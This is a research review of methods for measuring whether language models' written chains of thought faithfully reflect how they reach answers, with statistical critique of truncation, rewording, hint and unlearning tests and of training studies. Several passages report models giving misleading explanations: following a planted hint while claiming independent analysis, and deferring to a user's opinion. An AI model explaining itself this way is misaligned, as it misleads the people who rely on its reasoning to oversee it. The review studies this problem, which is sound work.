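GPT-2 hardly ever changes its answer, whatever is done to the text. On e-SNLI, it failed every time its steps were cut short, replaced with dots or given a planted mistake, because those tests require the answer to change. It passed every time the steps were reworded or the prompt suggested an answer, because those tests require the answer to stay the same.

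This also affects comparisons between better models. The base version of Falcon 7B passed the truncation test on 1 per cent of questions and the rewording test on 99 per cent. The chat version scored 54 and 50 per cent. So chat training made Falcon either far more faithful or far less, depending on the test. Across all 11 models, the truncation and rewording scores correlate at −0.91 on e-SNLI, −0.80 on ComVE and −0.64 on a set of questions about ambiguous pronouns. Leaving out GPT-2 barely changes the e-SNLI figure (−0.89).

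The table uses the published scores to give the Pearson correlation between each test's scores and accuracy across the 11 models on ComVE. It includes accuracy both when the models answered directly and after a chain of thought.

| Test | Correlation with direct accuracy | Correlation with accuracy after steps |
|---|---|---|
| Steps replaced with dots | 0.69 | 0.02 |
| Planted mistake | 0.41 | 0.07 |
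| Steps cut short | 0.35 | −0.06 |
| CC-SHAP (explained below) | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Suggested answer | −0.13 | 0.33 |
| Steps reworded | −0.52 | −0.10 |

A researcher who used only the dots would report that more accurate models are more faithful, while one who used only rewording might suspect the reverse. With 11 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.60 to be statistically significant. Only the 0.69 does, and one significant result among twelve correlations could easily be due to chance.

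The correlation also depends on which accuracy figure is used. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model got 94 per cent of these questions right when it answered directly but 48 per cent after a chain of thought, where guessing would get 50 per cent. Across the models, the correlation between the two accuracy figures is only 0.35.

### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness, because they compare some of a model's outputs with others. Self-consistency would be necessary for faithfulness. It would not be sufficient, because a model could produce its answer and its explanation through separate internal pathways that happen to agree.

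Their own measure, CC-SHAP, looks at how the model uses the input. To estimate how much an input token contributes to an output, they hide random parts of the input and measure how much the token changes the output's probability on average. This estimate is called a Shapley value. They calculate it for the answer and for each token of the explanation, rescale the values to make them comparable, and average over the explanation. The score is

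CC-SHAP = 1 − cosine distance(contributions to the answer, contributions to the explanation)

Suppose three input words contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to the answer. If they contribute 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the explanation, the score is 0.98. If they instead contribute 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 to the explanation, the score is 0.31. A score of 1 means the words contribute to the answer and the explanation in the same proportions, and a negative score means their contributions to the two tend to have opposite signs.

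Parcalabescu and Frank say that CC-SHAP, like the other tests, measures self-consistency, though it gets closer to the model's workings. They think it handles weak models better than the other tests do. But the highest average CC-SHAP score for any of the three tasks in their main table, 0.35, is for GPT-2 on ComVE, where the model was guessing.

Their objection applies more strongly to tests of disclosure than to tests of dependence. If deleting a step changes the answer, the answer depended on that step, whatever happened inside the model. An explanation that mentions the right factor is weaker evidence, because the model could have written it from general knowledge about such questions. Mayne and colleagues' experiment with explanations borrowed from other models suggests that this happens often.

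### Planting the reason

In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava work around the missing ground truth by giving a model a reason for its answer and checking whether a test can detect it. For example, they edit one copy of a model so that it treats Berlin as the capital of France, and another so that it treats London as the capital. When asked whether Paris is the capital, both copies should answer "no", but for different reasons. The explanation "Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second.

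A good test should give the faithful explanation the higher score. They define a test's diagnosticity as

*D* = (1/|*Z*|) × Σ 1[*F*(faithful) > *F*(unfaithful)]

*Z* is the set of explanation pairs, *F* is the test's score, and *D* is the share of pairs that the test orders correctly. Choosing at random would give 0.5. The researchers usually made the edit by putting the false fact in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to ensure each one stated its planted reason.

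The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on fact-checking and on counting how many objects in a list belong to a category.

| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps cut short | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Steps replaced with dots | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Planted mistake | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Steps reworded | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
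| CC-SHAP | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

Zaman and Srivastava also tested analogies and questions that need several facts. Rewording was the only test that scored above chance (0.5) for both models on all four tasks, but the difference was statistically significant in five of the eight measurements. No test did significantly better than chance on the questions that need several facts.

The differences between models are more worrying for correlations than the low averages. On fact-checking, the dots test put 82 per cent of pairs in the right order for Qwen but only 28 per cent for Gemma. If a higher score means a more faithful explanation in one model and a less faithful one in another, a correlation across models has no clear meaning. Zaman and Srivastava tried four of the tests on Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters and found no consistent trend in how well they worked. The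 planted-mistakes test had its lowest diagnosticity on two tasks, and its highest on another, with the 32-billion-parameter model, so a bend in a scaling curve could come from the test instead of the models.

Some of the failures look worse than they are. The test that inserts random words scored 0.000 throughout because it gives only a pass or a fail, so most pairs tie, and the formula counts a tie as a mistake. The test that uses dots scored 0.824 for Qwen on fact-checking when Zaman and Srivastava measured changes in probability, but 0.008 when they measured only whether the answer changed. A score near zero here means that the test can't tell the explanations apart any better than a coin toss could. The analogy results deserve little weight because the edits often failed.

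The benchmark also measures something different from most of the tests in the table. It measures disclosure, which is whether an explanation names the right reason, while truncating the steps measures dependence. A model that treats Berlin as the capital of France might still rely on the sentence "London is the capital of France", since it supports the same "no". The low scores therefore show that truncation can't replace a measure of disclosure, but not that it is a bad measure of dependence.

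### Do gains on one test carry over to others?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, asked whether training a model to do better on one test also improves its scores on the others, as it should if the tests measure the same thing.

They sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on OpenBookQA and LogiQA, using Lanham and colleagues' four ways of altering the steps.

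Training on each of four tests and checking the other three, with three models and two training methods, gives 72 comparisons per dataset. Scores on the other tests improved in 45 of them on OpenBookQA and 51 on LogiQA. If gains on one test were unrelated to gains on another, we would expect about 36 improvements. So the tests have something in common, but a gain on one does not reliably bring a gain on another.

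Rewording was again the exception. It is the only one of the four tests in which an unchanged answer counts as faithful. When Sun and colleagues trained models on planted mistakes, the rewording score fell in 8 of 12 cases. They suggest that training a model to react to changes in the text can make it react to harmless changes too.

A different kind of test makes a model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checks whether the answer changes. It did better as a training target, improving scores on the other tests in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA.

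Scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests measure different properties. Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose after training in every configuration. The scores measure how far the probability of the original answer falls, so training that raises this probability also leaves it more room to fall. Sun and colleagues claim to show only how far the tests agree, not that any of them is valid.

### Three classifiers, one set of answers

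In tests that plant a hint, the researcher has the advantage of knowing one factor that changed the answer, but someone still has to decide whether the explanation acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 answers used in *Lie to Me*. A search for 38 text patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4 per cent of them. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the remaining cases raised this to 82.6 per cent. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the only judge, the figure was 69.7 per cent.

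The gap was widest for answers that followed the supposed advice of a Stanford professor. The panel method found an acknowledgement in 97 per cent of these answers, and Claude found one in 54 per cent. In 883 cases only the panel method found one, and in 2 cases only Claude did. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B and that, after careful analysis, it also chooses B. The text mentions the professor but denies that the advice made a difference.

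Young considers both readings defensible. Claude's reading seems closer to disclosure here, because in all these cases the model switched to the suggested answer after seeing the hint. An explanation that mentions the hint but describes the answer as independent of it misleads the reader about what changed the answer.

The choice of classifier changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of 12 models by the panel method (98.9 per cent) and seventh by Claude's judgements (68.3 per cent). OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of 0.67.

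The correlation with accuracy is more stable, staying between 0.69 and 0.75 with all three classifiers. Their scores for individual models differ, but all three generally give less accurate models lower scores. This supports the correlation in Young's data, though all three classify the same text from the same models, so they could share the same errors.

### Checking one proxy against another

Researchers have also tried to validate scores by comparing them with something they trust more. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) proposed several scores that need no planted hint, then used hints to check them. On graduate-level science questions where a hint had changed the answer, four language-model judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint 89.4 per cent of the time, compared with 54.3 per cent for a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. A good score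 should therefore rank Qwen as more faithful.

One of the scores compares the model's answer probabilities when the answer can draw on the chain of thought with those when it can't:

Necessity = *D*ₖₗ(*p*(*A* | *P*, *C*) ‖ *p*(*A* | *P*))

*P* is the prompt, *C* the chain of thought and *A* the answer, and *D*ₖₗ measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. A larger value is meant to indicate that the answer depends on the chain. DeepSeek's value was significantly larger, so the score ranked the two models in the wrong order. Gradient-based scores ranked them correctly, and Jia and colleagues use those as their main measure.

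But the ranking may be wrong only as a measure of whether models disclose hints. Removing the chain of thought tests how much a model depends on it, and a model can depend heavily on its steps without mentioning a hint. DeepSeek might have needed its chain more and disclosed less, in which case the necessity score measured dependence correctly.

The success of the gradient scores is limited evidence too. With only two models, a worthless score has an even chance of ranking them correctly. Two of the gradient scores are the prompt's and the chain's shares of the same total, so when one goes up the other usually goes down, which makes them close to a single test. The chain's share adds up the contributions of all its tokens, so a longer chain may score higher just because it is longer.

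Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, compared two kinds of evidence from inside a model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down the model's internal activity into many separate features. They treated these features as concepts and recorded which were active when the model answered directly and when it answered after a chain of thought. One set of scores measures how much the two sets of concepts overlap. Another measures how far the probability of the answer falls when the shared concepts are removed.

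The overlap was fairly high, but its correlations with the effect of removing the concepts were weak or negligible. About 54 per cent of the cases with above-median overlap also had an above-median effect, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were unrelated. Two internal processes can therefore look alike even when what they share has little effect on the answer. This supports Parcalabescu and Frank's view that consistency is not enough to establish faithfulness, and it counts against using CC-SHAP or similar comparisons to measure it.

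The removal test shows that a direct answer and an answer after steps rely on the same concepts, but not that the written steps contributed to the answer. Wang and colleagues also kept only the questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without the steps, and Lanham and colleagues would have counted each of those answers as a sign of unfaithfulness.

The result also depends on which layer researchers examine. In Llama 3.1 8B, the fall in probability differed by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting either the highest value or the average over all layers. This choice could also change a ranking of models, because a model with a very high value at one layer and low values at many others would do well on the highest value and badly on the average.

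### Are the tests unsuited to self-explanations?

*From Plausible to Actionable* goes further and argues that existing tests of faithfulness are not suitable for self-explanations at all. Herrewijnen, Muscato and their co-authors give three reasons:

1. A model can answer the same question differently on different runs, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the researcher's edit.
2. Models react to trivial changes in a prompt, such as a missing comma, so an edited question that looks similar to people may not be similar to the model.
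3. A model may rely on what it learned in training instead of the text in front of it, and edited text can look odd enough to cause strange behaviour, including refusals.

Varying answers are fairly easy to handle. Researchers can repeat each question without an edit and subtract the changes that occur anyway, or they can always take the most probable next token, as Siegel and colleagues did.

Sensitivity to trivial changes is partly a property of the model rather than a fault in the test. If a comma changes the answer, the comma helped produce it, and an explanation that cites only the content of the question is incomplete. But this sensitivity undermines the usual interpretation of the results, that a word mattered for its meaning if removing it changes the answer. Suppose that removing "boring" from a film review changes the answer in 30 per cent of cases, and removing a random word changes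 it in 20 per cent. Only the extra 10 percentage points are evidence that "boring" mattered for its meaning. Tests that compare an edit with random edits of the same size already account for this.

The paper largely answers the last objection itself, because it acknowledges that when an explanation credits certain words and the answer stays the same without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. The odd text that editing can produce is a more serious problem, and the best reason to prefer methods that avoid it, such as Mayne and colleagues' pairs of real cases. Zaman and Srivastava plant reasons without editing the question, but they show that many tests do badly even then.

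The paper also needs such tests more than it acknowledges. Its main proposal is to judge explanations by whether people can act on them, but it says that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. Without a usable test of faithfulness, nobody could tell which explanations are unsafe to act on.

### Noise

Even a valid test gives a noisy score, and noise that is unrelated to the true values pulls correlations towards zero. The reliability of a score is the share of its variation that comes from real differences between models. Suppose accuracy has a reliability of 0.9, faithfulness has a reliability of 0.4 and the true correlation between them is 0.6. The expected correlation between the measured scores is

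0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

The variance shared by the two scores falls from 36 to 13 per cent. With these reliabilities, even a perfect correlation would produce a measured correlation of only 0.6.

Parcalabescu and Frank's data show how low reliability can get. On ComVE, the models' accuracy after a chain of thought has a variance of about 33 (in squared percentage points). Guessing on 100 two-option questions would produce a variance of 25 from luck alone, so the reliability is roughly (33 − 25)/33, or about a quarter. This is enough to explain why every correlation in the right-hand column of their table is weak. The models' direct accuracy varied far more, so luck affected it much less.

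Faithfulness scores can also change when a test is repeated. Parcalabescu and Frank ran their tests three times on seven models, and the results of the published tests varied considerably because the models wrote different explanations each time. CC-SHAP scores varied much less, which makes the measure more reliable in the statistical sense but doesn't show that it measures faithfulness.

Scores for single questions are even noisier, since each may rest on a single edit. A weak item-level correlation is therefore poor evidence that two properties are unrelated unless the researchers also report how reliable the scores are. Readers can then estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the example above, 0.36/0.6 gives back the true correlation of 0.6. The correction increases the uncertainty by the same factor as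 the correlation.

Noise can also inflate a correlation if the same chance event affects both scores. A model that makes several lucky guesses will look more accurate than it is, and if it repeats those guesses after a chain of thought, its same-answer rate also goes up.

### Mixing families of models

Studies often combine models from several companies. The table gives invented scores for two families.

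| Family | Model | Accuracy (%) | Faithfulness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Small | 40 | 30 |
| A | Medium | 50 | 25 |
| A | Large | 60 | 20 |
| B | Small | 70 | 60 |
| B | Medium | 80 | 55 |
| B | Large | 90 | 50 |

Within each family, larger models are more accurate and less faithful, and the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is exactly −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.72. The reversal is another case of Simpson's paradox, with families as the groups.

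Both figures can be useful. A company choosing between the families would do better with B if it wants faithful explanations. A developer planning a larger model in family A should expect less faithful explanations. It would be a mistake to cite the +0.72 to that developer as evidence that accuracy brings faithfulness, because family B's higher scores may come from a different kind of training. Six models from two families provide only one comparison between kinds of training.

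### Few models, and copies of the same one

Most model-level correlations are calculated from a few models. The table shows the 95 per cent confidence interval around an observed Pearson correlation of 0.6 for different numbers of models, which match some of the studies described earlier.

| Models | Study with this many | Interval around 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Yeo and colleagues | −0.41 to 0.95 |
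| 10 | Kalyvas and colleagues | −0.05 to 0.89 |
| 12 | Young | 0.04 to 0.87 |
| 34 | Siegel and colleagues (open instruction-following models) | 0.33 to 0.78 |

A sample of six models is too small to distinguish a strong positive relation from a moderate negative one. Young reports the same problem for the agreement between two of his classifiers, where the interval around 0.67 runs from 0.16 to 0.90.

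These intervals are valid only if each model is an independent piece of evidence, but related models share training data, designs and methods. Suppose a researcher finds a correlation of 0.6 across six models and then adds a compressed copy of each, with identical scores. The copies add no new evidence and the correlation is still 0.6, but the calculated interval shrinks from between −0.41 and 0.95 to between 0.04 and 0.87, which makes the result statistically significant.

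Real studies contain milder versions of this. Parcalabescu and Frank's 11 models are GPT-2 and five pairs, each made up of a base model and its chat version. Siegel and colleagues' 75 models include 34 similar pairs. The more alike the models in each pair are, the less independent evidence the sample contains. If they are nearly identical, the effective sample size is closer to the number of model families than to the number of models.

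### Scores near the top of the scale

A correlation depends on variation, and scores vary little when most models are close to 100 per cent. In Young's data, for example, the six most accurate of the 12 models have accuracies between 85 and 91 per cent. Under the panel method, these six acknowledged between 91 and 99 per cent of hints, and the correlation between their accuracy and acknowledgement rates is 0.09. Under Claude's stricter judgements, they acknowledged between 68 and 90 per cent, and the correlation is 0.63.

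With six models, neither figure is reliable. But someone who used only the panel method might conclude that disclosure stops improving once models are good enough, when the score may already have been near its maximum. A harder test would help distinguish these possibilities. Accuracy benchmarks have the same problem. If all the models score near the maximum, the benchmark can't show whether better models explain themselves differently.

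### What a study should report

The most useful thing a study can publish is a table with one row for each model, listing its family, its accuracy with and without written steps, its score on each test and the number of questions each figure is based on. Readers can then recalculate a correlation within families, with an unusual model left out, or with a different definition of accuracy.

The study should also report how reliable its scores are. An easy way to estimate this is to split the questions randomly in half and check how well the models' scores on the two halves agree. Repeating the test with new explanations shows how much the scores vary between runs. Researchers can calculate a confidence interval by repeatedly resampling whole model families instead of single models, so that near-copies don't make a result look more certain than it is.

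Researchers should use at least two tests with different weaknesses. If a study of dependence uses a test that rewards changed answers, it should add one that rewards unchanged answers after a harmless edit, and report how often answers change with no edit. A model that rarely changes its answers, or changes them at random, can't do well on both tests. Researchers should also say whether each test concerns dependence or disclosure, how many scores lie at either end of the scale, and which answers they left out. To draw conclusions about single answers, they also need correlations across questions within each model, calculated separately for right and wrong answers.

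Young recommends that researchers who use a language model to judge explanations publish its full instructions, use at least two classifiers and report the range of results instead of a single figure. This need not cost much, since he paid $48.99 for Claude to judge all 10,276 answers.

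## Why might the three properties move together, and what happens when training changes one?

More accurate models also tend to be larger, newer and trained on more data, so a correlation across existing models can't show why accuracy, plausibility and faithfulness move together. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one could contribute. But each would lead to different results if someone changed one thing about a model and left the rest alone.

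| Proposed cause | Proposed by | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong models settle the answer before they write | Lanham and colleagues | Answers depend less on the written steps as models improve |
| Strong models hold the content of the steps in their weights | Bentham and colleagues | Deleting the text leaves the answer alone, but erasing the knowledge from the weights changes it |
| Training on human writing and approval rewards convincing explanations | Agarwal and colleagues | Such training raises plausibility but not necessarily faithfulness |
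| Greater ability improves answers and explanations alike | Mayne and colleagues, for weak models | All three properties rise together, and training that raises ability raises faithfulness |
| The faithfulness score partly measures accuracy | Bentham and colleagues | The correlation changes with the test |

The causes in the top two rows both imply that a strong model can answer without its written steps, so deleting the steps doesn't show which one is responsible. A model that settles on its answer early might have got it from anywhere, including a hint, and then written steps to fit. If the model instead holds the content of the steps in its weights (the numbers it learned in training), it may go through the same steps without writing them, and the text may describe them correctly. Neither explanation fits the longer box-swap problems, which the models could solve only by writing out the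 steps.

Training on human approval could lower faithfulness, because raters may mark down a true explanation that sounds bad, such as "Your note named Rome".

### Must accurate models reason differently from people?

Bentham and colleagues drew a striking inference from their correlation between accuracy and the normalised same-answer rate. If accurate models' chains of thought are also plausible, they wrote, such models "reason differently from people in all cases where they solve the task well". The argument seems to need three premises:

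1. A model that does a task well has a high same-answer rate on it.
2. A high rate means that the written steps don't describe how the model reached its answers.
3. Plausible steps describe how a person would reach those answers.

If all three are true, the model must have reached its answers in some way that a person would not.

But a high same-answer rate can't support the second premise. Suppose the question is whether the capital of the country where the Nile meets the sea is north of Nairobi. A model writes that the Nile meets the sea in Egypt, that the capital of Egypt is Cairo, and that Cairo is north of Nairobi. Without a chain of thought, it might still recall Egypt, then Cairo, then compare the latitudes before it produces a word. It would answer "yes" both times, and its written steps would be plausible and accurately describe what it did. It would also have reasoned much as a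 person does. Bentham and colleagues themselves suggest that capable models might work in roughly this way.

The third premise is also doubtful, because people don't always reach an answer the way they describe. A geography teacher might know the answer immediately and still write out all three steps for a pupil. A model that did the same would be behaving as people do, but its explanation would be unfaithful. "All cases" also goes beyond the evidence, since the correlation was between models' averages on whole benchmarks, not between single answers.

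Bentham and colleagues made the remark partly to warn that such an odd consequence might mean something is wrong with the measure. But the consequence doesn't follow, so it gives no reason to doubt the measure.

### Erasing a step from the weights

Researchers have to change the model instead of the text to find out whether it uses the content of a reasoning step without writing it out. Bentham and colleagues proposed finding the parameters that store each step, disturbing them, and comparing the effect with that of disturbing random parameters. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues tried a similar approach in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025).

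Their test has three stages:

1. The model answers a question directly, then writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. They train a copy of the model to make one of those sentences less probable. They alter only layers that earlier work had linked to stored facts, and target only content words, so that the model doesn't forget how to write an explanation.
3. They ask the altered copy for a direct answer and compare it with the original one.

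They repeat the last two stages for each sentence, starting from the original model each time. The chain counts as faithful if erasing any one sentence changes the answer. They don't give the altered copy the chain, so a changed answer can't come from having the chain in its input.

Tutek and colleagues used only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The chains of thought for these questions would all count as unfaithful by the same-answer rate. The table averages the results over four sets of questions about science, sport and general knowledge, with up to 250 questions in each. It also includes the effect of planting a mistake in the text, for comparison.

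| Model | Answer changed after erasing a step (%) | Answer changed after a planted mistake (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67 | 48 |
| Mistral 7B | 48 | 34 |
| Phi-3 mini | 40 | 42 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 24 |

Erasing a step changed the answers to between 22 and 71 per cent of the questions, depending on the model and dataset. In 12 of the 16 combinations, it had more effect than planting a mistake. The models could answer without the text but often needed the knowledge in it, as the second cause in the table predicts.

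Some of the changes may come from general damage to the model. The altered copies' accuracy on MMLU hardly changed, but erasing a sentence changed between 0.5 and 5.2 per cent of the answers to other questions from the same dataset. The chains have about five sentences, and one changed answer is enough for a chain to pass. If the damage from each sentence were independent, damage alone would cause between 2 and 23 per cent of chains to pass. The measured rates are higher than this in all 16 combinations, though for Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA the measured rate is only 31 per cent, against 20 per cent expected from damage alone.

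A harder problem is that some sentences state the answer. Training a model not to write "so the answer is Cairo" could make it less likely to answer "Cairo", regardless of how it reached that answer. In one published example, erasing the sentence that stated the model's conclusion lowered the answer's probability, as did erasing other sentences. Leaving such sentences out of the test would show how many chains pass because of the reasoning before the conclusion.

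An unchanged answer is also ambiguous. Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound, because the erasure may not have removed what it targeted, or the model may have other ways to reach the same answer. That could explain why the larger Llama model changed its answers about half as often as the smaller one. The larger model could equally be less faithful, and two models are too few to tell which explanation is right.

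A chain can also pass the test and still omit something that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the test to chains that a hint test had classed as unfaithful. The knowledge in such a chain might well have helped produce the answer, even though the chain left out the hint.

Tutek and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each of 100 steps supported the model's answer. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.15 with how much erasing the step lowered the answer's probability. Excluding steps whose erasure made the answer more likely raised the correlation to 0.27. Plausibility and faithfulness therefore seem to have a weak positive relation, since 0.27 is statistically significant but accounts for only 7 per cent of the variation. The researchers instead take the result as further evidence that the two are unrelated. People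 might also give a background fact a low rating because it doesn't support the answer by itself, even if the model's answer depended on it.

### Training for right answers

Researchers can test the causes more directly by comparing the same model before and after training. If greater ability makes explanations more faithful, training a model to answer better should also make its explanations more faithful.

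In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) compared versions of two 7-billion-parameter models, MiMo and Olmo 3. Some versions had learned from worked examples, some from reinforcement learning, and some from both. The reinforcement learning mainly rewarded correct final answers in the right format and did not reward answers for following from the reasoning steps.

Their benchmark contains 7,186 questions on seven kinds of task, from mathematics and code to legal decisions. For each question, another model wrote a flawed argument for a wrong answer. The researchers placed it at the start of the tested model's thinking section, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue. To count as faithful, the model must meet three conditions:

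- Its original reasoning and answer agree.
- After the insertion, its reasoning and answer follow from what came before, or the text openly explains the change of mind.
- The insertion changes the conclusion of its reasoning or its answer.

The scores below include only questions on which the inserted argument contradicted the model's original reasoning.

| Training after the base model | MiMo 7B (%) | Olmo 3 7B (%) |
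|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| Worked examples | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 58.7 | not tested |
| Both | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Han and colleagues conclude that adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples can make reasoning less faithful. Reinforcement learning alone hardly changed MiMo's score, so the harm seems to require both kinds of training. They suspect that the rewards don't depend on coherence, and tested this by scoring reasoning from four DeepSeek models with a publicly available reward for step-by-step text. Incoherent outputs scored slightly higher on average (0.67 versus 0.63 for coherent ones), although the order reversed in two of the four models.

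The third condition gives a different reason for the fall. Suppose a model first works out that three boxes of 4 pens hold 12 pens, and the inserted argument gives 7. If the model goes on to answer 7, it passes. If it answers 12 without mentioning the inserted argument, it fails, as it should on a test of coherence. But if it writes "that is wrong, 3 times 4 is 12" and answers 12, it also fails by the published formula, because the insertion has changed neither its conclusion nor its answer. A model that learns to reject bad arguments will therefore score lower, even if it says that it is rejecting them.

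Scores on separate tasks give this some support. On mathematics, where mistakes are relatively easy to catch, MiMo scored 7 per cent after both kinds of training and 34 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. On legal decisions, it scored 86 per cent after both and 78 per cent after reinforcement learning alone. However, Han and colleagues found that incoherence after the insertion caused more failures across their 12 main models than a lack of influence did, so open corrections are unlikely to explain everything.

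The abstract says that faithfulness can fall while accuracy holds up, but the main text gives no accuracy figures for these versions. It does report a correlation between accuracy and faithfulness across combinations of model and task, which is 0.09 (95 per cent interval −0.14 to 0.31) after controlling for model and task. This gives no clear sign that a model is more faithful on the tasks where it does unusually well. Because controlling for the model removes the differences between models' averages, the correlation can't show whether more accurate models are more faithful.

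### Accuracy up, faithfulness down, and the reverse

Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, trained one set of models to classify text correctly and another to explain themselves faithfully. They used the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Tulu 2 on three tasks: classifying social media posts by sentiment, classifying news headlines by topic, and determining whether one sentence follows from another.

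To construct the explanations, they hid each word of the input in turn and found the one whose absence most lowered the probability of the model's answer. For "I hate waking up early", this might be "hate". They then trained the model to explain its answer in one of three ways: naming the word, repeating the sentence with the word blanked out, or replacing the word so that the answer would change. An explanation passed the test if the change it implied altered the answer.

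The table averages the published scores over both model sizes, all three tasks and all three kinds of explanation.

| Training | Accuracy (%) | Faithful explanations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 76 | 18 |
| Correct labels | 91 | 14 |
| Constructed explanations | 72 | 30 |

Training on correct labels raised accuracy by 14 points but lowered faithfulness in 12 of 18 comparisons. Training on explanations raised faithfulness in 15 of the 18. The faithfulness scores look low because changing one word often isn't enough to change an answer. On sentiment, even the explanations constructed for the 7-billion-parameter model passed only 34 per cent of the time. Its score of 30 per cent after learning to name the word is therefore close to the most this kind of explanation could achieve.

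When Doi and colleagues trained models on one kind of explanation, accuracy on news topics fell from 75 to 53 per cent in the smaller model and from 82 to 60 per cent in the larger. They nonetheless report no significant loss of accuracy from training on explanations.

These results count against the idea that better answers automatically bring more faithful explanations. But learning the labels for three narrow tasks isn't the same as becoming more capable in general. It may also make a model so confident that removing any one word doesn't change its answer, as perhaps happened when Fayyaz and colleagues trained models on medical biographies. The explanations would then score lower even if the model were just as good at identifying its most important word. Comparing the effect of removing the named word with that of removing a random one, before and after training, would distinguish these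 possibilities.

### Rewarding disclosure

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded explanations that help an observer predict a model's behaviour. In their main setting, they added a cue to a question, such as a user's opinion, and had the model reason and answer. A second model, acting as the observer, read the reasoning and predicted what the first would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning, up to ten times, until the observer predicted correctly. They then trained the first model on the successful versions and against the failed ones.

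The training did not reward the model for resisting the cue, so it could keep deferring to users as long as it said so. In one example, a woman ate the last doughnut after her husband said he was saving it, and the user suggested that this was not morally unacceptable. Before training, the model agreed and reasoned that the offence was minor. After training, it gave the same answer, but wrote that people would typically judge the act unacceptable and that it would adjust its response to match the user's view.

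They scored the observer by

Score = √(hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate))

Here a hit is an influential cue that the observer detects, and a false alarm is a harmless cue that it labels influential. On one dataset, training raised the hit rate from 12 to 87 per cent while the false alarm rate stayed below 3 per cent. If the false alarm rate were exactly 3 per cent, the score would be 34 per cent before training and 92 per cent after.

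Across four datasets, the score of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b rose by 31 to 48 points. An observer that saw only the answers didn't improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text. Accuracy usually fell by 1 or 2 points, but Hase and Potts think that also rewarding correct answers could prevent this. They did not report human ratings of the explanations.

The table gives results for Qwen3 models on MMLU.

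| Model | Cue | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | New cues, not used in training | 35 | 61 |
| 235B | New cues, not used in training | 35 | 70 |
| 235B | Cues in favour of an answer | 34 | 72 |
| 235B | Cues against an answer | 53 | 57 |

Before training, the largest model disclosed its cues no better than a model with about a sixtieth as many parameters, but it improved more with training. This suggests that greater ability can help a model learn to disclose its reasons, but doesn't by itself make the model disclose them.

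The improvement did not extend much to cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. Hase and Potts also separately trained the model on ordinary related questions instead of cues, much like the pairs in Mayne and colleagues' study. This raised the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than its reasoning becoming more informative. Training on questions with cues did not improve results on ordinary related questions, and training on ordinary related questions did not improve results on questions with cues.

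### Mentioning the word that mattered

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning on post-hoc explanations. They inserted either a random word or a suggested answer ("My teacher believes the answer is A") into a question. The model earned a reward of 1 if its explanation mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer, or left out one that had not, and 0 otherwise. They scored the results with the phi-CCT, which is 0 when explanations mention influential insertions as often as non-influential ones.

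| Model | Insertion | Before | After | After, on new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Random word | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3 8B | Random word | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Suggested answer | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3 8B | Suggested answer | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The gains are large on the datasets used for training. On new datasets, the scores for random words are close to zero, but those for suggested answers are higher, especially for Qwen.

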